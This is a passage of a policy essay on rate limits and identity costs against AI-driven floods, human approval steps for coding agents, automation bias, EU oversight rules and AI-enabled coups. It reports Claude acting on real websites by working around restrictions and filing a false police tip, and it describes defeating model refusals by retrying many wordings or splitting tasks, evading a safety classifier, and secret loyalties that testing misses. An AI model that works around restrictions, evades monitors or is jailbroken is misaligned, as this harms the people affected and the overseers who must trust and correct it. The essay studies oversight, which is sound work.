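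One of the FTC's examples fits the price formula closely. Ticketmaster allowed six tickets per person for a Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas, and the broker allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273. That is an average of fewer than six per account, so every account could have looked like a fan's. Even if each account had cost $20, the limit would have added less than $4 to the broker's cost per ticket, and a ticket might resell for hundreds of dollars more than its price. With margins that large, only a penalty or a requirement for an identity that the broker could not buy would make a difference.

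A purchase limit also works only if the seller wants to enforce it, and a seller that profits from higher volume can't be relied on to do so. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, alleging that they knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits because Ticketmaster earns a second fee when a ticket is resold on its site. According to the complaint, a company review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts. Live Nation denies wrongdoing.

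### Institutions flooded with AI submissions

Many institutions never needed a formal limit because writing to them took effort. Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws in software, are an example. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that less than 5 per cent of the reports it received in 2025 described a real flaw, compared with more than 15 per cent in earlier years. Many of the false reports were plausible and written by AI, and volunteers spent hours disproving them. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

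Ending the bounty removed the payment for reports but didn't change the effort needed to submit one. By April, Stenberg said that the worthless reports had stopped, though good ones, most of them made with AI, were arriving faster than before. Better AI models may have contributed more to this improvement than the end of the bounty did, since Linux maintainers noticed a similar improvement at about the same time without having cancelled a bounty. The improvement also didn't save the volunteers time, because a real flaw takes longer to deal with than a false one.

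Open-source projects face the same problem with proposed changes to their code. In February 2026 GitHub began letting them refuse all proposals from outsiders. Some projects now accept contributions only from people whom an existing contributor has vouched for. This makes a new identity harder to establish, because the newcomer has to earn somebody's trust, but it also prevents people from starting as outsiders, as many of today's maintainers did.

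The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, chose a conventional rate limit. Since September 2025 it has considered no more than six applications a year from any lead researcher. It introduced the limit after some researchers, apparently with AI's help, had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Such a cap is hard to evade because a lead researcher needs an institution and a record of work, which nobody can acquire in bulk. It should also affect few honest applicants, since hardly anyone wrote more than six applications a year without AI.

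Public consultations are harder to protect. American agencies let anyone comment on a proposed rule without verifying their name. In 2017 a college student used software to send the FCC more than 7 million comments under invented names, according to New York's attorney general. Identical wording used to expose such campaigns, but AI can now write each comment differently. In 2025 an air-quality agency in southern California received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to phase out gas heaters. The emails were sent through an AI-powered campaign service, and when staff wrote to a few of the supposed senders, some replied that they had not sent anything.

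A cap of one comment per person in a public consultation would achieve little without identity checks, and those would deter an employee who wants to describe a company's practices anonymously. Agencies can instead count a thousand versions of one argument once, because a consultation is not a vote. This works as long as officials or their software can detect that the arguments are the same, and politicians are not swayed by the number of emails.

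Courts already have several kinds of friction. Opening an ordinary civil case in an American federal court costs $405, however cheaply AI drafted the complaint, though judges can waive the fee for people who cannot afford it. The fee covers the whole case, so someone who has paid it can usually file further motions at no charge, and each one takes the judge's time and costs the other side money. A judge can order a person who abuses this to ask permission before filing again. Such an order doesn't restrict anyone else, but it requires proof of abuse, so it comes only after the damage is done.

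### Making identities expensive

The formula suggests that a limit works best when each person has only one identity to use up. The two main proposals for achieving this are to identify agents and to identify people.

An agent identifier is a label that lets a site recognize which AI agent it is dealing with and perhaps who is responsible for it. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed such identifiers in 2024, and internet companies have since developed ways for an agent to sign its requests cryptographically, so that another program cannot impersonate it. A site could then apply one combined rate limit to all of a company's agents, however many copies the company runs. It could also complain to whoever is responsible when an agent misbehaves.

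An abusive agent will not identify itself, so sites have to set stricter limits for all unidentified visitors, including people who just want to read anonymously. And if an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, sites can combine their records of what its owner reads, buys and asks about. This recreates the mosaic problem that courts have struggled with in location tracking, where records that reveal little individually reveal much more together.

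Personhood credentials are meant to let sites limit each person's activity without identifying them. Steven Adler and colleagues described them in 2024 as digital proof that the holder is a real person, without showing which one. An issuer, such as a government, checks applicants and gives each person at most one credential. The holder's device then uses cryptography to produce a different pseudonym for each site. A site can recognise a returning user and apply a limit to her, but it cannot link her to her pseudonyms on other sites, even with the issuer's help.

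The credential's holder can let an AI agent use it, so the credential does not prove that a person is at the keyboard. This is acceptable if the purpose is to limit how much each person's agents do. The larger risk is that people will rent out their credentials. If a poor student will rent one out for $20, an identity costs $20, and the arithmetic is the same as before. With several issuers, one person could also hold several credentials.

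Exclusion may be a more serious problem than evasion. Around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, so a credential based on government papers would leave them out. A biometric credential doesn't need papers, but people must trust the issuer with data about their bodies. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans irises to establish that each person is unique, and in 2024 Spain's data-protection authority ordered it to stop collecting the data. Bans are also harsher when identities are scarce. A user banned by mistake can replace a ten-cent account but may have no way back onto a site that rejects their only credential. The need for a working appeals process therefore grows as a limit relies more on unique identity.

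For most purposes, a weaker measure is enough. A site could let new or anonymous visitors do a little, and ask for a credential only from people who want to do a lot. Casual readers would keep their privacy, and honest heavy users could choose between giving up some of theirs and waiting.

### Models that nobody meters

A provider can count requests only if they pass through its computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer then can't suspend a user's account or limit their requests. The user can run as many copies as the hardware allows and remove any limit built into the accompanying software. Stricter limits at the large AI companies would therefore push some abusers towards open-weight models, which are only some months behind the best closed ones.

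When an agent posts a comment, buys a ticket or files a bug report, the receiving site can count and limit these requests without knowing which model produced them. The same limit also covers people, simple scripts and future models. The receiving site is therefore the better place for a rate limit whenever the harm consists of acts on that site.

A site's rate limits don't affect harms that an agent can do without contacting the site. For example, an agent can identify pseudonymous writers from records already on its owner's disk without making any requests that an outsider could count. The only useful limit in that case is an earlier one, on downloading such records in bulk.

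A scammer can also spread harm so thinly that no recipient notices. Sending one message to each of a million people stays within any limit that a recipient could set. Only a company that carries many of the messages, such as an email provider or a phone network, can see that they belong together. But that company may profit from carrying them, as can happen with robocalls.

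## Human approval steps for AI agents

Unlike a rate limit, which counts an agent's actions without anyone reviewing them, a mandatory approval step makes the agent stop and ask a person before it acts. The lawyer's approval for searches of intercepted messages is a similar step. But an agent may ask for approval a hundred times in an afternoon, and the person answering is usually the one who wants the work finished.

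Agents need some kind of check. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites in ways it should not have, sometimes by working around restrictions. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that in one case Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site.

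### How an agent asks permission

The best-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. The model proposes an action, such as deleting a folder, and the program that runs the model checks it against the user's rules. If the rules don't determine whether the action is allowed, the program shows the user the command and waits for an answer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in manual mode the program waits for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Reading a file usually needs no permission.

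Users can write a standing rule that allows a type of command, let the agent edit files inside one folder without approval, or bypass nearly all approval requests. A request to run a command may also let the user approve it and switch to an automatic mode.

Developers decide how often an agent must ask for human approval. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described a default under which every file change and every command needed approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not grow with its abilities. On that view, an approval request is a form of preserved inefficiency. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that two browser agents, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, instead gave users no way to step in once a task had begun.

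### What users approve

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if one command in a hundred were dangerous. The users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for commands, and almost all of them had one broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests bypassed.

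Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Once per session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. A classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

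| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But even if people were four times as careful with their own projects, they would catch only 54 per cent. In August Anthropic made classifier review the default for individual and team plans, and has since extended this to every plan. Most actions in Claude Code therefore no longer involve human approval unless the user asks for it.

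The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Everyone who relies on the classifier shares its blind spots, so an attacker who finds a command it misses can use that command widely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

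Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. Some were probably safe but unwanted, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger, but it suggests they read what they are approving. A developer who wants a person's judgment would do better to ask rarely, about a plan or an irreversible act. However, a plan doesn't show every command that will follow from it.

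### Do experienced users supervise differently?

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users still supervised the agent, but did so by watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

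That is plausible, but the same numbers have other explanations, some of which Anthropic gives in a footnote. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and newcomers approved each step partly because the default settings required it. People also interrupted mainly to get better work rather than to protect anyone. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Preventing a dangerous act was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented one.

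Interrupting also requires the user to be watching at the right moment. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a database takes effect at once.

*SWE-chat* (2026) provides an independent check, using coding sessions that developers had agreed to publish. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns and objected to its work after about 46 per cent of prompts. Most of these objections came after the agent had finished, which leaves time to correct code but would be too late to stop an email from being sent. The objections also did not prevent security flaws. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, it contained 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it all, although users objected about as often in both cases.

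The two studies differ on how often the agent stops to ask questions. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* found that it asked in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than people interrupted it. It may ask less often now, because the automatic mode encourages it to keep working without asking.

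Anthropic used its findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes, which it said would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It preferred to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The experiment with dangerous commands supports Anthropic's objection to mandatory approval. But monitoring is harder for a regulator to enforce, because watching a screen doesn't leave a record the way an approval does.

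### A reviewer's judgment and a reviewer's time

A human approval step can let a reviewer judge each action and, because review takes time, cap the number of actions. If n reviewers each work for time T and spend time t on each action, they can handle nT/t actions. Ten reviewers who spend six minutes on each action can handle at most 800 in an eight-hour day. At 1.2 seconds per action, the average review time at Cigna, they can handle 240,000.

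Suppose one proposed action in a hundred is harmful, careful reviewers catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones, and hurried reviewers catch 13.6 per cent, the same share the testers caught.

| | Six minutes each | 1.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed in a day | 800 | 240,000 |
| Harmful actions proposed | 8 | 2,400 |
| Harmful actions that get through | About 1 | About 2,070 |

The harm rises about 2,600-fold. The larger volume multiplies it by 300 and poorer judgment by almost nine, so in this example the cap on volume protects people more than careful judgment does. Even if the hurried reviewers were as accurate as the careful ones, 240 harmful actions would get through each day.

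The cap on daily approvals is also easier to lose, because rules seldom mention it. It disappears when a manager asks for faster work or when reviewers get used to saying yes. A legislature that wants a cap could set one directly, and a computer can enforce it without a reviewer. Where human judgment is also needed, a law could limit how many approvals one person may give in a day. Much of the delay would fall on people with harmless requests. If 8,000 requests are waiting and the office handles 800 a day, the last one waits ten days.

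An approval step does not protect outsiders if the reviewer wants the harm. A programmer who checks an agent's commands has a reason to stop it from deleting his files, but a scammer would approve the fraudulent messages his agent writes. Approval by the agent's own user therefore mainly protects against accidents. Protecting other people from the user requires a reviewer who works for somebody else or has a duty to refuse harmful actions.

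### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Participants watched gauges, and some had help from a computer that was usually right. Those with help missed events the computer didn't point out, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable gauges contradicted it.

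Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but they are still often misled. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

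Rare dangers are hard to notice even without a machine's advice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Whoever approves the actions of a usually safe agent faces the same problem.

Airport X-ray systems insert pictures of weapons into scans of ordinary bags so that screeners regularly have something to find. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test for people who approve an agent's actions. An institution would plant proposals containing serious errors, block them from taking effect, and measure how many the reviewers catch. It would also record how long each approval takes and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the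 institution's policy states.

Some experiments have found less deference to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm on families claiming childcare benefits, which may have made them more suspicious of algorithms. The result also doesn't show that people catch errors, since a reviewer who trusts a colleague and a computer equally could miss mistakes by either.

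### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and argued that they assume people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence contradicts. Such policies can also do harm. Instead of defending a faulty system, a government can say that a person makes the final decision, and the public may accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the employee who signed gets the blame instead of the officials who bought the system.

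Green proposed moving the burden to the institution, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the system went into use.

Other scholars reply that badly designed oversight is a reason to design it better. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argued that an effective overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. Johann Laux (2023) proposed building institutions on the assumption that overseers may fail, for example by making them justify their decisions and having more than one person decide. Both proposals support much of Green's point, because a law that only requires "a human" guarantees none of these conditions.

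Robodebt is a harder case for Green's critique, because the harm grew after the government removed a human check. But the officers who did that check had gathered new facts, and a person who only approves a finished answer adds much less. This suggests that a rule should require the reviewer to work something out independently, such as the dates on which a claimant worked, before she sees the computer's conclusion. Agencies prefer to ask only for a signature because this independent work would cost more.

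Anthropic's experiment is close to the kind of test Green wanted, because it measured whether people could do the checking. It also led the company to drop the routine human step. But the company tested its own product and made the decision itself, whereas Green wanted the people affected by a public system to have a say.

### The EU's rule of two people

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many of those used in hiring, lending and policing. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their results, and stop them. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy for a habit that also affects experts. The article sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of reviews.

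It is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner.

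The benefit depends on whether the two people judge independently. Suppose each would wrongly confirm half of all false matches. If they work separately, both will confirm only a quarter of them. If the second person simply follows the first, they will still confirm half. Requiring both to agree also blocks more correct matches. If each independently rejects a fifth of the correct matches, together they reject 36 per cent, and some victims wait longer for an arrest.

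Human approval can fail as a safeguard when the reviewer relies on the same evidence as the software, as happened before a wrongful arrest in Detroit in 2020. Face-recognition software had linked Robert Williams to the theft of watches from a shop, and a security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs. She had not seen the theft, only the video from which the police took the picture for the search, so her choice added little independent evidence.

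The reviewers' skill also matters. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested people on lists of similar faces that passport software had selected. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Two untrained people may protect a suspect less than one specialist. The Act does not specify how much training is "necessary".

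The rule also lets EU or national lawmakers waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match can do the most damage in these areas.

The two-person rule is not yet in force. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

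### Decisions made "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not cover decisions that are required by a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

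A company could evade the word "solely" by adding an employee who approves everything, much as American call centres used clicker agents. European regulators advised early on that a token gesture does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had cut off drivers its software suspected of fraud. The court found that Uber's human involvement had been little more than symbolic.

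In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on the credit scores that the German company SCHUFA calculates and banks use to decide whether to lend. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. A bank employee's signature at the end therefore does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

These rulings let judges examine whether the person who signed off on a decision actually reviewed it, but usually only after someone has lost a job or a loan and gone to court. Article 22 also does not cover most of what an agent does for its user, because actions such as deleting a file or sending a thousand advertisements seldom have legal or similarly serious effects on a particular person.

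### Abuses that need many people

Third, a human step can let someone refuse an order that is wrong even if the paperwork is correct. Large abuses of power have usually needed soldiers, clerks, drivers and engineers, any of whom might refuse, delay or tell someone. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

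Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI no longer needs their consent. They identified three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties that testing fails to detect, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

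A calculation shows what the leader would gain. If a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them cooperate is about 0.6 per cent. The true chance would be higher, because people copy their colleagues and fear punishment, so their decisions are not independent. A plot can also survive some refusals. Governments have found enough willing people to carry out many atrocities, and the officials who objected to Robodebt did not stop it.

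Officials who can refuse orders can also refuse just ones. In the 1950s, officials in the American South obstructed court orders to desegregate schools, harming black children. The freedom to refuse is most valuable when an order is unlawful or abusive, but officials decide for themselves which orders those are.

### Can a model refuse in a person's place?

Anthropic tries to build the missing refusal into the model. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. Anthropic writes there that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed "many human hands", and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution absolutely prohibits helping in the most extreme cases.

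A model has some advantages over a frightened official because it has no family to threaten or pension to lose, and it doesn't tire after 50 requests. If governments and companies use the same model for much of their work, its refusal could obstruct a plot at many points at once.

Copies of a model are not independent of one another in the way people are. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of refusing each new wording of a harmful request. Someone who tries 60 wordings has about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will work, and can then use it on every copy. They can also divide the task into pieces that look harmless. Human clerks can be given such pieces too, but they sometimes talk to each other and may notice how the pieces fit together.

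A plotter can also replace a model that refuses, either by switching to another supplier or by training the refusals out of an open-weight model. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-purpose models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it. Replacing an army takes longer, and the soldiers know why they were dismissed.

That knowledge is the biggest difference, because a person who refuses can warn colleagues, speak to a journalist or testify in court years later. When a model refuses, perhaps only the person who made the request finds out. Claude's constitution tells it, at least for now, essentially to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. There are good reasons for this, since a model can misread a situation or fall for forged evidence, and a false accusation harms whoever it names. But it means that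 a model that refuses to help can do little to tell others what it was asked to do.

What a model refuses also depends on who controls its training. A hundred officials given an order can each judge it by their own conscience, but one company's training shapes every copy of its model. A government may reasonably object to a private supplier having that much influence over lawful policy, as the US defence department did in its dispute with Anthropic. If the government controls the training instead, the model is least likely to refuse the people who command it.

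A model that refuses harmful requests is a useful extra barrier, but it cannot replace the people whose cooperation a plot would otherwise need. To protect those refusals, a law could require several people from different institutions to approve any change to what a powerful model will refuse, and let outside auditors confirm that the model in use is the one they tested. Developers make such changes far less often than agents run commands, so reviewers could spend days on each one.
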